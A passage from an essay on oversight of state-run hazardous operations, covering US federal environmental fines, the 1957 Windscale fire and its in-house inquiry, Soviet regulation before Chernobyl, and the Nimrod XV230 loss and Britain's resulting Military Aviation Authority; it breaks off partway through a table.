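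States and private citizens do not have this problem, because they do not work for the president. Most of the major environmental laws allow *citizen suits*, in which a state or a private person or group asks a federal court to enforce the law. The Y-12 and Fernald cases both relied on such provisions. In the late 1980s, EPA tried to let outsiders enforce its agreements with other agencies. After finding a violation of the hazardous waste law, it would negotiate a list of measures and deadlines with the agency, then add a clause declaring them to be "requirements", because citizens could sue over requirements. No court had tested the tactic by 1990.

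An outsider can sue only over a violation it knows about, so citizen suits work best where permits and monitoring data are public, but they are much less useful against a secret programme. OSHA's rules for agencies allow no similar suit, so a worker at the army depot cannot ask a court to fine the Army for the unguarded press.

### Does it make sense to fine the state?

One objection to fining a federal agency is that the fine only moves public money around. A fine under state law goes from federal taxpayers to the state, while one under federal law returns to the US Treasury. Nobody in the agency loses their own money, and a large fine could take funds from the work that would make the site safe. The Supreme Court raised a similar concern in the Fernald case, that punitive fines could drain federal funds even when the responsible official was willing and able to comply in future.

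A fine can influence a federal agency partly because its managers care about their own budget, even if they don't care about the Treasury's. A fine that comes out of that budget leaves less for other projects, and the managers have to explain why. But this works only if the agency itself pays. The federal government has a permanent, unlimited account, the Judgment Fund, which pays court judgments and settlements when no other money is legally available. Under a 1979 ruling on Clean Air Act penalties, an agency that agreed to pay a state's administrative fine had to use its own money, while the Judgment Fund paid if a court imposed the fine. An agency could therefore save money by refusing to pay until somebody sued.

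A House report suggested that fines under the 1992 Act would work in the same way. In his *Statement on Signing Legislation Waiving Federal Immunity Relating to Solid and Hazardous Waste*, President Bush (1992) objected that this would remove any coercive effect on agencies and turn the waiver into "a revenue sharing program". He directed that fines come from agency appropriations "unless otherwise required by law". He was right about the incentives, but the Act does not specify who pays, and a signing statement cannot change the law on the Judgment Fund. A legislature that wants fines to affect an agency should specify the source of payment in the statute.

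Even then, the amounts may be too small to matter. The $250,000 at stake at Fernald was less than 0.005% of the $5.5 billion that Bush requested for DOE's environmental work for 1993. A fine of that size is more useful as an official finding that the agency broke the law, which a state or a member of Congress can cite when arguing for repairs. There is also less reason to worry that fines take money away from safety, because the 1992 Act generally requires states to spend them on environmental protection or enforcement, although not necessarily at the site of the violation.

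Fines cannot help if Congress refuses to fund the repair. It is a crime for a federal manager to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, and no court can order Congress to appropriate it. At Hanford, a former plutonium production site, DOE promised Washington state that it would try to obtain cleanup money, and the two sides postponed deciding whether a lack of funds would excuse a missed deadline.

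Fining the contractor avoids the dispute between agencies, and the Justice Department does not object to it. In 1990, however, DOE was still reimbursing its contractors for almost all fines and legal costs, except in cases of wilful misconduct or bad faith, and it conceded that this weakened the deterrent. It proposed to stop reimbursing profit-making contractors, except where DOE had ordered the violation or had failed to fund a fix after the contractor reported the problem. This was fair because each fine would have fallen on whoever could have prevented the violation.

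## How Britain's atomic authority inspected itself before the Windscale fire

Nobody can fine or censure a state operator until somebody finds a violation, and in 1957 nobody outside Britain's atomic programme had the job of inspecting its reactors. The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, a public body, made plutonium for nuclear weapons, developed reactors and checked its own safety. It needed planning consent for what it built and ministers' approval to dispose of radioactive waste. But the government had set no code for building or running reactors safely, as the minister Reginald Maudling later told Parliament (Hansard, 1959). The Authority was still regulating itself when a reactor caught fire at its Windscale works, on the coast of north-west England.

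### How the reactor caught fire

Windscale had two *piles*, an early type of reactor built from graphite. Workers loaded uranium fuel, sealed in aluminium cans, into horizontal channels through the graphite, where some of the uranium turned into plutonium. Fans blew two tons of air a second through each pile to cool it, then up a chimney more than 400 feet tall. If a can burst, the air could carry radioactive material up the chimney.

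Neutrons from the fuel also knocked carbon atoms in the graphite out of position. The displaced atoms stored *Wigner energy*, which could escape suddenly as heat. To get rid of it safely, operators used a procedure called a *Wigner release*. They stopped the airflow and used the nuclear reaction to warm the graphite, so that the atoms moved back into place and gave off their energy. Temperatures would normally level off and then fall, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025).

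Operators began a release in Pile No. 1 on 7 October 1957. The next morning they heated the pile again, although parts of it were still getting hotter. The official inquiry thought the second heating had most likely burst one or more fuel cans, and that the exposed uranium had then started the fire. On 10 October, instruments showed temperatures rising when they should have been falling, and workers found fuel burning in the core.

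The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, estimated that about 120 channels were alight. Workers tried to push the burning fuel out with steel rods. Carbon dioxide had little effect. Water might have caused an explosion, but by the morning of 11 October Tuohy had no alternatives left, and his team turned on the hoses at 8.55. The fire went out only when he also switched off the fans, which had been cooling the firefighters but supplying the fire with air.

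Filters on the chimney caught some of the radioactive material, but iodine-131 escaped and settled on grass. Cows that ate the grass produced contaminated milk, which was most dangerous to young children. The Authority worked with the Milk Marketing Board's local manager to stop milk from farms near the site. The ban eventually covered about 200 square miles and ended about six weeks after the accident. The Authority paid farmers £60,000 for the milk they threw away.

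### What the engineers already knew

In 1947, Terence Price, a new recruit at the Harwell research laboratory, calculated what would happen if a pile caught fire and its cooling air went up the chimney unfiltered. Leonard Owen, who chaired the committee designing the piles, told him not to be silly, because nobody could filter that much air. Price took his concern to more senior colleagues, and it reached Harwell's director, Sir John Cockcroft, who insisted on filters. By then the chimneys were so far along that builders had to put the filters at the top, and engineers called them "Cockcroft's follies". No procedure had required an answer to Price's calculation. Britain had the filters in 1957 because a famous scientist had taken up the argument.

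Nobody with Cockcroft's influence seems to have done the same for Wigner energy. The designers had built the piles before they knew about it, and the piles had too few instruments for a release. The October 1957 release was only the eighth at Windscale, and the process was still poorly understood. Wikipedia's *Windscale fire* also reports earlier discharges from the piles, including a leak of strontium-90 in early 1957.

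The official nuclear historian Lorna Arnold called the fire "an accident waiting to happen". Production pressure helps to explain why the Authority kept running the piles anyway, although the evidence for this is mostly indirect. The piles supplied plutonium for Britain's bombs, and Pile No. 1 also held cartridges for making tritium, which is used in thermonuclear weapons. Macmillan, the prime minister, was close to restoring the wartime atomic partnership with the United States. Arnold told Barnaby (1998, *No stranger to fall-out*) that Britain's success in designing a hydrogen bomb did much to persuade the Americans. A long shutdown to fit better instruments would have interrupted supplies at a bad time, and the Authority, which would have had to order it, was also responsible for delivering the plutonium.

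### The Authority investigates itself

On 15 October, the Authority's chairman, Lord Plowden, appointed a committee of inquiry with Macmillan's approval. Sir William Penney, who led it, ran the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, the customer for Windscale's plutonium, and was a full member of the Authority, according to The National Archives' *Committee of Inquiry into the Accident at Windscale No 1 Pile*. The other members were Harwell's deputy director and two professors on the Authority's panel of engineering consultants.

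The committee started work on 17 October. It interviewed 37 people, some of them more than once, examined 73 technical exhibits and reported to Plowden on 26 October. Arnold thought some of the witnesses must have been exhausted, since they had only just put out the fire. The *Journal of Radiological Protection* later reprinted the committee's findings as *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* (2017).

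Several MPs wanted an independent inquiry. Macmillan replied that the members of Penney's inquiry had no connection with the Authority's industrial group, which ran Windscale, and that he could think of nobody with Penney's knowledge who was not directly concerned with the work (Hansard, 1957). George Brown, an opposition MP, argued that the choice of investigators mattered more than usual because the public learned so little about atomic work. The government did ask the Medical Research Council for its own view of the health evidence, at the Authority's suggestion.

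Penney's committee found that the second heating, "too soon and too rapidly applied", was the primary cause of the accident. It praised the response to the fire and thought that harm to anyone's health was most unlikely. But although its members were insiders, the committee was also very critical of the Authority's equipment and organisation, and Macmillan described its report as written with "scrupulous honesty, even ruthlessness".

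The committee's report was probably weakest in how it divided the blame. By naming the second heating as the primary cause, it drew attention to the people on shift and away from those who had given them too few instruments. Arnold believed this was unfair to Ronald Gausden, the pile manager, and his staff. She also concluded that the precise cause remained uncertain, because the fire might have started in a fuel can or in one of the tritium cartridges. Penney had considered the cartridges less likely but could not rule them out.

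### What Macmillan published and what he kept back

Macmillan did not publish Penney's report. On 8 November he gave Parliament a White Paper (a government policy document) containing a less technical version of it, which Penney's committee had also prepared. According to Nuclear Engineering International, this version summarised the findings on the cause faithfully, but the full report described the danger more vividly. For example, Penney described fears that water would cause an explosion and blow out the filters, and that hotter graphite might ignite the whole pile.

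In his introduction to the White Paper, Macmillan attributed the accident partly to poor instruments and partly to "faults of judgment by the operating staff". He added that weaknesses of organisation had caused those faults, a point the paper's critics sometimes leave out. The press still began looking for culprits, and at least once named somebody who had been absent throughout.

Macmillan also gave Parliament three assurances, which Hansard records:

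- He said that the accident had happened during "a routine maintenance operation". He was right to deny that anyone had been running a special experiment, and Penney found no evidence of one. But "routine" was a misleading word for a procedure that the Authority had carried out only seven times before and did not fully understand.
- He said that there was no evidence of significant harm to any person, animal or property. Nobody had died, and the Medical Research Council had reviewed the health findings. By 1988, however, many people believed that the fire had caused dozens of fatal cancers. Such cancers take years to appear, so a lack of evidence after four weeks was not very reassuring.
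- He said that the accident had no bearing on the new civil power stations. This was mostly fair as a point about design, because those stations used carbon dioxide in a closed circuit and did not blow air through the core into the atmosphere. It was less fair as a point about management, since the Authority was also advising the builders of those stations on safety.

The government said publicly that it was withholding the full report because the committee had written it to help the Authority manage Windscale, it dealt with a defence installation, and readers would need specialist knowledge. For these reasons, the government said, publication would not be "in the national interest". Privately, Macmillan feared that such a critical report would shake public confidence in the nuclear programme and help Americans who opposed atomic cooperation with Britain. Arnold later found Macmillan's copy,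 which had notes in red on every page.

The full report became public in January 1988 under the rule that opened most government papers after 30 years. *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*, a Reuters story in the Los Angeles Times, reported that officials had tried to recover every circulating copy, while an American atomic energy team had received information from the inquiry. Labour's Robin Cook complained that the government had trusted the Americans with facts it would not give its own citizens. The Authority's secretary said the main concern had been how full disclosure would affect American perceptions. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the Authority wanted to publish everything, but Reuters reported that Macmillan ordered the rewriting after some Authority members had expressed concern about the findings.

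The government answered in Hansard (1988) that the newly released records contained nothing about the causes or effects of the fire that was not already public. This defence has some merit. In the House of Lords in 1957, Viscount Stonehaven had praised the White Paper as frank and found no attempt at "whitewashing". Sharing a document with an ally also doesn't prove that it was safe to publish. But readers in 1957 had no way to check whether the summary was fair. Macmillan, the minister responsible for the Authority, had approved the inquiry, chosen what to publish and answered Parliament's questions about it.

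### The Fleck committees

Macmillan also asked Sir Alexander Fleck, an industrialist from outside the Authority, to chair three committees on the Authority's organisation, health and safety, and the technical evidence respectively. Fleck had the experience to judge how a large company should be run, but he depended on the Authority for the science because, as Macmillan admitted, nearly all the experts worked for it in one way or another.

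Unlike Penney's report, the organisation and technical reports were published in full as government papers. The organisation committee recommended new senior technical posts in the industrial group, and the Authority broadly accepted its advice in January 1958. In July, the technical committee advised that Pile No. 2 could run again once the Authority had fitted better instruments and carried out a Wigner release.

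When the MP Arthur Palmer asked that January about an independent inspectorate for all nuclear sites, Maudling replied that the Authority should study the health and safety report first (Hansard, 1958). Two weeks later, the government announced that it would introduce licensing and inspection. Meanwhile, the Authority strengthened its own Safety Branch. Fleck's work therefore improved the Authority's self-regulation, while outside regulation applied to other operators.

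### Licences for everyone except the Authority

The Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959 made it unlawful to build or operate a reactor on land without a licence from the Minister of Power, or from the Secretary of State in Scotland. The minister could attach safety conditions covering design, construction, operation and maintenance, and could revoke the licence. A new Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, a forerunner of today's Office for Nuclear Regulation, advised the minister and checked the sites. Operators also had to hold £5 million of cover and pay for radiation damage even if they had not been negligent.

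Parliament was willing to license some state operators, since most of the first licence holders were going to be the state-owned electricity boards. But it exempted government departments and the Authority, which had just had the fire. Lord Mills, the Minister of Power, defended the exemption (Hansard, 1958). He said one department did not normally license another, an argument much like the US Justice Department's objection to lawsuits between agencies. He added that the Authority's work was mainly experimental, so inspectors would need close daily contact with it and as much expertise as its own scientists. Without a much larger inspectorate, he argued, the work would be delayed. Maudling made the same case in the Commons, asking in Latin who would guard the guards.

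This argument had some force in 1958, when Britain had few nuclear experts outside the Authority. But Pile No. 1 was a production plant, not an experiment. An inspector can also ask for a written case that a procedure is safe, and refuse permission if the case has gaps, without knowing more than the operator. Mills also relied on the Authority's absolute legal duty to prevent radiation injury and damage, but that duty dated from 1954 and had not prevented the fire.

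The government planned for the prime minister to direct the Authority to follow the licensing department's codes "so far as practicable", instead of requiring it to hold a licence. The new inspectorate also recruited from the Authority. Its first chief inspector, Major-General S. W. Joslin, had worked there, and Gausden joined the inspectorate in 1960 and became chief inspector in 1976. Inspectors who had run a reactor knew where to look for trouble, but they might have found it harder to challenge former colleagues.

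Parliament repeated the exemption in the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. The exemption ended on 31 October 1990, 33 years after the fire, when *The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 (Repeal and Modifications) Regulations 1990* deleted the words "other than the Authority" from the licensing rule. The Atomic Weapons Establishment was licensed later.

### Signs a reviewer can look for

A reviewer who visited Windscale in September 1957 could have found good reasons to postpone the next Wigner release, though they could not have predicted the fire. The written instructions for the release would have been the most useful document to request. David Mosey, who worked in nuclear safety in Canada and wrote a study of reactor accidents, found that the person in charge had no formal written guidance beyond a memo of fewer than a hundred words. Reviewers can make the same request at any site, starting with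 the dangerous jobs that staff do only once or twice a year.

Another useful check is to ask the safety staff separately who can stop the work. Mosey found that Windscale had not clearly defined the responsibilities of its chief safety officer, group medical officer and health physics officer. If such staff give different answers, probably none of them will stop a job in time. It also helps to ask when a junior employee's safety concern last delayed production. If the only examples needed somebody as eminent as Cockcroft, most concerns probably lead to no action.

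The reviewer should then compare the instruments with the hazard, because operators may have excellent readings for normal running and very few for the unusual operation most likely to go wrong. The reviewer can also learn from how staff talk, for example when they joke about a safety device or call a poorly understood procedure routine.

Emergency plans show whether managers believe an accident could happen. Lord Lawson, a former miner, told the House of Lords that the Authority's lack of arrangements for an accident struck him because mines had trained rescue teams (Hansard, 1957). Many sites with one of these weaknesses will never have a serious accident, and Mosey had the benefit of hindsight. Several in the same operation are much stronger grounds for halting it than one alone.

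Past incidents, including small ones, are also worth checking. The reviewer should find out who appointed the investigators, whether any of them depended on the plant's output, and whether anyone outside the operator and its minister has read the full report.

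## Why the Soviet nuclear inspectorate could not prevent Chernobyl

Britain had no outside inspectorate for its atomic sites when Windscale caught fire. The Soviet Union had a nuclear safety regulator when Unit 4 of the Chernobyl power station in Ukraine exploded during a test on 26 April 1986, but the regulator was less than three years old and had almost no influence over the reactor's design or the test. Thirty-one people died as a direct result of the explosion, according to Macleod's *Chernobyl* (2016), and experts still dispute how many others the radiation killed later.

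### Who designed, ran and inspected Soviet reactors

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also made the country's nuclear weapons, was in charge of reactor design. Two of its institutes were responsible for Chernobyl's type of reactor. NIKIET, a design bureau, employed the chief design engineer, and the Kurchatov Institute supervised the science. The Ministry of Power built and ran the Chernobyl station.

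The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, to which the reactor's designers belonged, also did some of the inspecting. According to *History*, a chronology by the present Russian regulator Rostechnadzor, a 1970 decree split supervision among this ministry, a department of the health ministry and the state committee for industrial and mining safety. Medium Machine Building had its own nuclear safety inspectorate from 1972.

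On 19 July 1983 the government created a separate State Committee to supervise nuclear safety, but the supervisors did not leave the ministry until 1984, according to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7. INSAG-7 includes a report by a commission of the Soviet regulator. The commission, chaired by the engineer Nikolai Steinberg, did not consider the State Committee independent even after 1983, because the committee belonged to the same state authorities that built the plants and generated the electricity.

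The supervisors had some power on paper, because designers had to list every way a reactor broke the safety regulations and get permission for each one. The documents for Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4 listed no violations, and three supervisory bodies approved the safety report between January and May 1975. Steinberg's commission later found that the design had broken nine articles of the nuclear safety regulations. Supervisors who could not tell, or did not check, whether a design needed an exception could not use their power to refuse one.

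The new committee inherited this design and had no practical way to change it. It also had little chance of stopping a ministry's plant, because the Soviet Union had no law on nuclear power. In 1991, after several reforms, Steinberg's commission still described the regulator as having no legal basis, no economic means of control, and no staff or money for the job. An order to close a plant would therefore have needed support from the ministries or the Communist Party. The committee could not appeal to the public either, because the government kept nuclear accidents secret.

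### How a shutdown button could increase the power

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet type with about 1,700 fuel channels running through a large block of graphite. The graphite slowed down neutrons, which kept the nuclear reaction going. Water flowed through the channels to remove the heat, and it also absorbed some of the neutrons. This made the reactor dangerous at low power:

1. When water boiled, steam took its place. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons, so the reaction sped up, produced more heat and boiled more water. Engineers call this effect a *positive void coefficient*.
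2. At normal power, other effects kept this feedback under control. At low power, the water entering the reactor was already close to boiling, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of steam.
3. After a cut in power, xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, built up in the fuel. Operators compensated by pulling out control rods, which made the steam feedback stronger.
4. Each control rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. When the rod was fully out, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out, and the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up.
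5. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully, which was too slow to stop a sudden surge.

At 1.23 a.m. on 26 April, the reactor was running at 200 megawatts of heat, a small fraction of its normal power. It had the equivalent of eight control rods in the core, while the rules required at least 15. An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later the power passed 530 megawatts, and after another six seconds an alarm indicated that a fuel channel had burst. In INSAG-7, the IAEA's advisers were not certain what had started the surge, but thought that the control rods were probably decisive.

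### Who knew about the flaws

Measurements at the Leningrad station, the first with RBMK reactors, had shown since 1973 that the void coefficient increased as the fuel aged. On 30 November 1975, an accident there destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. The day after the accident, the Soviet government approved the technical design for Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4.

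Specialists in the Ministry of Medium Machine Building did not believe a faulty channel was the whole explanation. In 1976 the Kurchatov Institute called for an additional, faster shutdown system, and a ministry commission recommended more work on the problem. The designers switched to more enriched fuel to make the reactor more stable, but as this fuel aged, the void coefficient rose to about its old level. Engineers installed the faster system only after Chernobyl.

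Physicists discovered the rod flaw in late 1983, while starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4. In December, the Kurchatov Institute warned that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. In February 1984, NIKIET told the plants that it planned to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150 of the 211. Nobody added this limit to the operating procedures, apparently because many people thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. The limit was also too weak, since it would have allowed operators to run the reactor with the equivalent of three to five rods in the core.

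In May 1983 Samoilov, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, concluded in *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations* that the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl stations were extremely dangerous. The KGB sent its reports on construction flaws at Chernobyl to the Communist Party, not to the ministry or to specialists, according to LB.ua's *Purely Soviet (self-)destruction* (2026).

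The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the designers wrote to Chernobyl's managers about the problem with the rods and got no reply, so some of the managers had probably heard about it, but the operators had not. Different organisations ran the stations and rarely exchanged information, and accidents were kept secret from plant staff as well as the public. Operators knew about the 15-rod minimum but thought its purpose was to spread power evenly through the core. Nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it. They also could not easily check the number, because a computer about 50 metres from the controls took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

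This secrecy was older than the RBMK. In September 1957, less than two weeks before the Windscale fire, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a plutonium plant near Kyshtym in the Urals. Many insiders knew about the explosion, but the government concealed it. According to the blog essay *Lessons of Chernobyl* (2020), wide study of Kyshtym might have made Chernobyl less severe, even if it had not prevented it. This seems reasonable, because an open investigation of a waste tank would not have covered control rods but could have taught officials when to warn and evacuate people. Officials did not evacuate Pripyat, the town beside Chernobyl, until the day after the reactor exploded.

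### The test that nobody outside the plant reviewed

The test was meant to make the station safer. If the station lost outside power, its backup diesel generators needed more than 60 seconds to reach full speed. Engineers hoped that a turbine could drive the cooling pumps during that time as it slowed down. They should have tested this before Unit 4 went into service in December 1983, five months after the government created the State Committee. By April 1986, several attempts had failed.

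Managers treated the test as electrical work, although it changed the power supply to the reactor's cooling pumps and required staff to disconnect the emergency cooling system. Steinberg's commission thought such a test should have needed approval from the designers and the regulator, but the rules did not require it. Macleod, drawing on a book by the Soviet engineer Grigori Medvedev, reports that the plant sent its plan to the regulator in January 1986 and took the lack of a reply as consent. Both accounts may be true, since the managers could have sent the plan without being required to. If Medvedev is right, the regulator did not object in the three months before the test.

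The plan was to run the test at 700 megawatts. The grid controller still needed Chernobyl's output and delayed the test about nine hours, until after the night shift had taken over. The power then fell to 30 megawatts, and the operators could raise it only to 200. They changed the test conditions on the spot and went ahead. A competent reviewer would probably have asked in advance what the staff should do if they could not reach the planned power.

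### How the operators got the blame

Like Penney's inquiry at Windscale, the first official inquiry was not independent. Its chairman, Alexander Meshkov, was first deputy minister of Medium Machine Building, the ministry whose institutes had designed the reactor. His commission blamed an interruption in the flow of cooling water, which later analysis did not confirm. But V. P. Volkov, a specialist at the Kurchatov Institute, had already told the institute's director on 1 May that the reactor's design, not the operators, was at fault.

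On 3 July, Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, reported to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. The record of the meeting, Politburo (1986), shows that he cited both staff violations and serious design flaws, but considered the staff's mistakes more important. He also called RBMKs "potentially dangerous" and wanted to stop building them, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl*. The Politburo dismissed the head of the State Committee, Yevgeny Kulov, along with a deputy power minister, a deputy director of the design institute, and Meshkov, according to the news report *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident*.

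Soviet scientists gave foreign experts a different account in Vienna that August. They attributed the accident to an extremely improbable combination of violations by staff and did not mention the rod flaw. INSAG, the IAEA's expert group, had no independent data from the reactor. It found the explanation plausible and largely repeated it in a report the following month, INSAG-1. In 1992 it revised its conclusions:

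| Issue | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts | Forbidden | No rule forbade it, but one should have |
| Disconnecting the emergency cooling | A violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, and did not affect the accident |
| Blocking the automatic shutdown for a loss of both turbines | This shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor earlier |
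| Having too few rods in the core | A violation | Still a violation, but much more dangerous than the operators knew |
| Design of the control rods | Rod flaw unknown to INSAG | Probably decisive |
| Regulation | Little discussion | Ineffective and not independent |

INSAG still criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot when they knew the reactor was not in the planned condition. It also thought the position of the rods would have weakened the emergency shutdown even with a better design.

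The revision came too late for the six people whom a Soviet court had convicted in July 1987. Five worked at the plant, including the director, the chief engineer and the deputy chief engineer, who each received ten years in a labour camp. The sixth, Yuri Laushkin, was an inspector from the State Committee and received two years. None of the six had designed the reactor. Laushkin may have neglected his duties, but an inspector at one plant could not have made NIKIET change its control rods.

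### How inspectors reopened the case

After the accident, the regulator recruited people with more experience of running reactors. Its new chairman, Vadim Malyshev, had run the Beloyarsk nuclear plant since 1973, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Pick New Head of Nuclear Power Committee*. Steinberg had been Chernobyl's chief engineer and had worked on restarting its surviving reactors. In 1987 the regulator set up its own technical centre, SEC NRS, according to the centre's *About centre*.

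Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the new investigation began after one of the regulator's inspectors, Alexander Yadrikhinsky, concluded that the designers had flagrantly broken the safety rules. In 1989 Steinberg argued that the regulator had a duty to investigate. Malyshev agreed, but warned that the political consequences could be serious.

NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute refused to give the commission the reactor data. It got access through a senior judge at the Supreme Court, which still had the evidence from the criminal investigation. The papers were radioactive, so the court kept them in a separate room, where Steinberg's team worked and made copies. Specialists at the Ministry of Medium Machine Building also helped, and Steinberg credited them with most of the important research into the causes. Western analysts had published the theory about the rods earlier,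 but the commission could compare the design with Soviet regulations. INSAG relied heavily on the commission's findings and printed its report in full.

The regulator did all this without a nuclear law to support it. Its inspectors succeeded because they understood reactors, found a source of evidence that the designers did not control, and had a chairman willing to take a political risk. However, investigating an old accident is easier than shutting down a plant that the government wants to keep running.

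### Would a stronger regulator have made a difference?

One objection is that the real causes were a bad design and an economic system that encouraged it. *Chernobyl Was a Communist Disaster, Not a Nuclear One* (2026), an opinion article in Reason, identifies central planning and secrecy as the deeper problems. There is good evidence for this view. Planners compared three types of reactor for Chernobyl, and the RBMK came last on engineering and economic grounds. In 1968 the ministries chose a gas-cooled reactor, but they switched to the RBMK the following year because its equipment was easier to obtain. According to Steinberg, Soviet industry could not mass-produce the steel vessels for another type, and the government wanted nuclear power quickly to export more oil and gas. The designers limited sudden shutdowns to avoid disrupting the electricity supply.

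Economic pressure explains why the Soviet Union built RBMKs better than it explains why the country left a flaw in the control rods uncorrected for more than two years after physicists found it. Less than six weeks after the accident, officials announced several fairly simple measures. Operators had to keep most rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core, and the minimum number of rods rose from 15 to 30. A regulator could have demanded these changes in 1984 without asking the government to give up its reactors.

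INSAG believed that independent review would surely have exposed the design flaws and, together with formal approval of changes, would have gone a long way towards preventing the accident. But the designers already knew about the main flaws, so the problem went beyond finding them. The Soviet Union had nobody outside the ministry who could demand an answer from the designers and keep the reactors shut until they gave one. A government so determined to produce electricity might have overruled such a regulator as well, since a regulator can stop a plant only if the government will accept the lost output.

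## Building a regulator inside a defence ministry after the Nimrod loss

The Soviet inspectorate could not make a ministry act on a safety warning. Britain's Ministry of Defence also failed to act on warnings about its Nimrod aircraft, and 14 people died when one caught fire in flight in 2006. The ministry then created an in-house regulator with the power to stop military flying. The ministry has since published enough about the results for outsiders to judge how well the arrangement works.

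### How Nimrod XV230 caught fire

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in flight from a tanker aircraft and headed for its surveillance area over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes after refuelling, the crew reported warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Within a minute, the fire had broken through the pressurised hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar and began to descend, but sent their last radio message five minutes after the first warning. A Harrier pilot flying above them then saw the aircraft explode.

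The RAF's Board of Inquiry had to work mostly from photographs and recording equipment, because enemy forces cut short the search of the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. It concluded that fuel had probably touched the crossfeed duct, a very hot pipe that carried air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, explains that the duct ran through the bottom of a compartment where fuel could pool, close to a tangle of fuel pipes. The fuel probably reached the duct through a gap between two types of insulation, according to the ministry's summary in Wired-Gov (2007).

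The danger had built up in stages. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, its successor added a cooling unit to the hot-air system in about 1979, and the same company installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. The fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling, although it may have come from a leaking pipe coupling.

In the mid-1980s, flight tests of another version of the Nimrod revealed the risk of fuel reaching a hot pipe. The RAF confirmed to FlightGlobal that nobody then corrected the problem on the version that included XV230. In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227, which should have led the ministry to look again at the whole system.

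### A safety case that left the hazard open

The ministry had another chance to find the problem between 2001 and 2005, when it produced a safety case for the Nimrod, which cost £400,000. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister whom the defence secretary appointed in December 2007, later examined this work in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes failures by all three organisations. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that the job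 was finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team did not read the company's reports carefully, and then rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. This is a strong claim, but the analysts had already listed H73 as a hazard and only had to finish assessing it.

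A safety case can pass through three organisations without anyone checking its most important argument. Haddon-Cave found that auditors of the ministry's safety cases tended to examine the process used to write them rather than whether their conclusions were right. A reviewer should first ask for the list of open hazards, then pick the worst one and trace the evidence for its rating.

### Cuts, reorganisation and a warning from 1998

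Haddon-Cave's independence was not obvious at the start. Pennington noted in *Normalisation of Deviance* that the review had no statutory powers, sat in ministry premises and used some staff on loan from the ministry. William Penney had similar disadvantages when he investigated the Windscale fire. But the government published Haddon-Cave's report, which criticised ten individuals at the ministry and its contractors, and Pennington thought its conclusions left no doubt that the review was independent.

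*Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, traces the weak oversight to a 1998 defence review. The ministry cut its budget by 3% between 2000 and 2003 and also assumed it would become 3% more efficient each year. Its logistics organisation, which supported aircraft in service, had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead.

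The Nimrod project team had to deliver these savings while supporting operations in Iraq and Afghanistan. It also had to keep the old aircraft flying longer because their replacement was late. The same team was responsible for the safety case. Its leader said he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed the level of airworthiness supervision above him.

In July 1998 the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do as much as before with far fewer people and fewer working aircraft. At a meeting that September, officials dismissed the report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". In the following years the ministry dismantled the inspectorate, abolished the post of RAF chief engineer and stopped carrying out full airworthiness audits.

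The cuts help explain why the ministry wasted its best chance to correct the design, because the people who might have challenged the project team either had gone or were busy with savings and reorganisation. The cuts did not create the fire hazard, since all three design changes came before 1990 and the RAF had missed the flight-test warning long before 1998.

### The regulator that Haddon-Cave proposed

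Haddon-Cave wanted a single authority that would regulate the airworthiness of military aircraft but not buy, maintain or fly them. The ministry agreed within seven weeks. In the Ministry of Defence's *MOD announces new Air Safety Authorty* (2009), the air marshal in charge of buying and supporting aircraft accepted the need for more independence from "those who deliver aircraft day to day to operations".

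The ministry did not adopt the whole design. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, part of an outside audit in 2012, compares what he proposed with what the ministry did:

| Haddon-Cave's proposal | What the ministry did by 2012 |
|---|---|
| One regulator for all three services and the organisation that buys equipment | Created the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) on 1 April 2010 |
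| A full-time head of three-star rank, one of the most senior in the armed forces | Appointed an air marshal |
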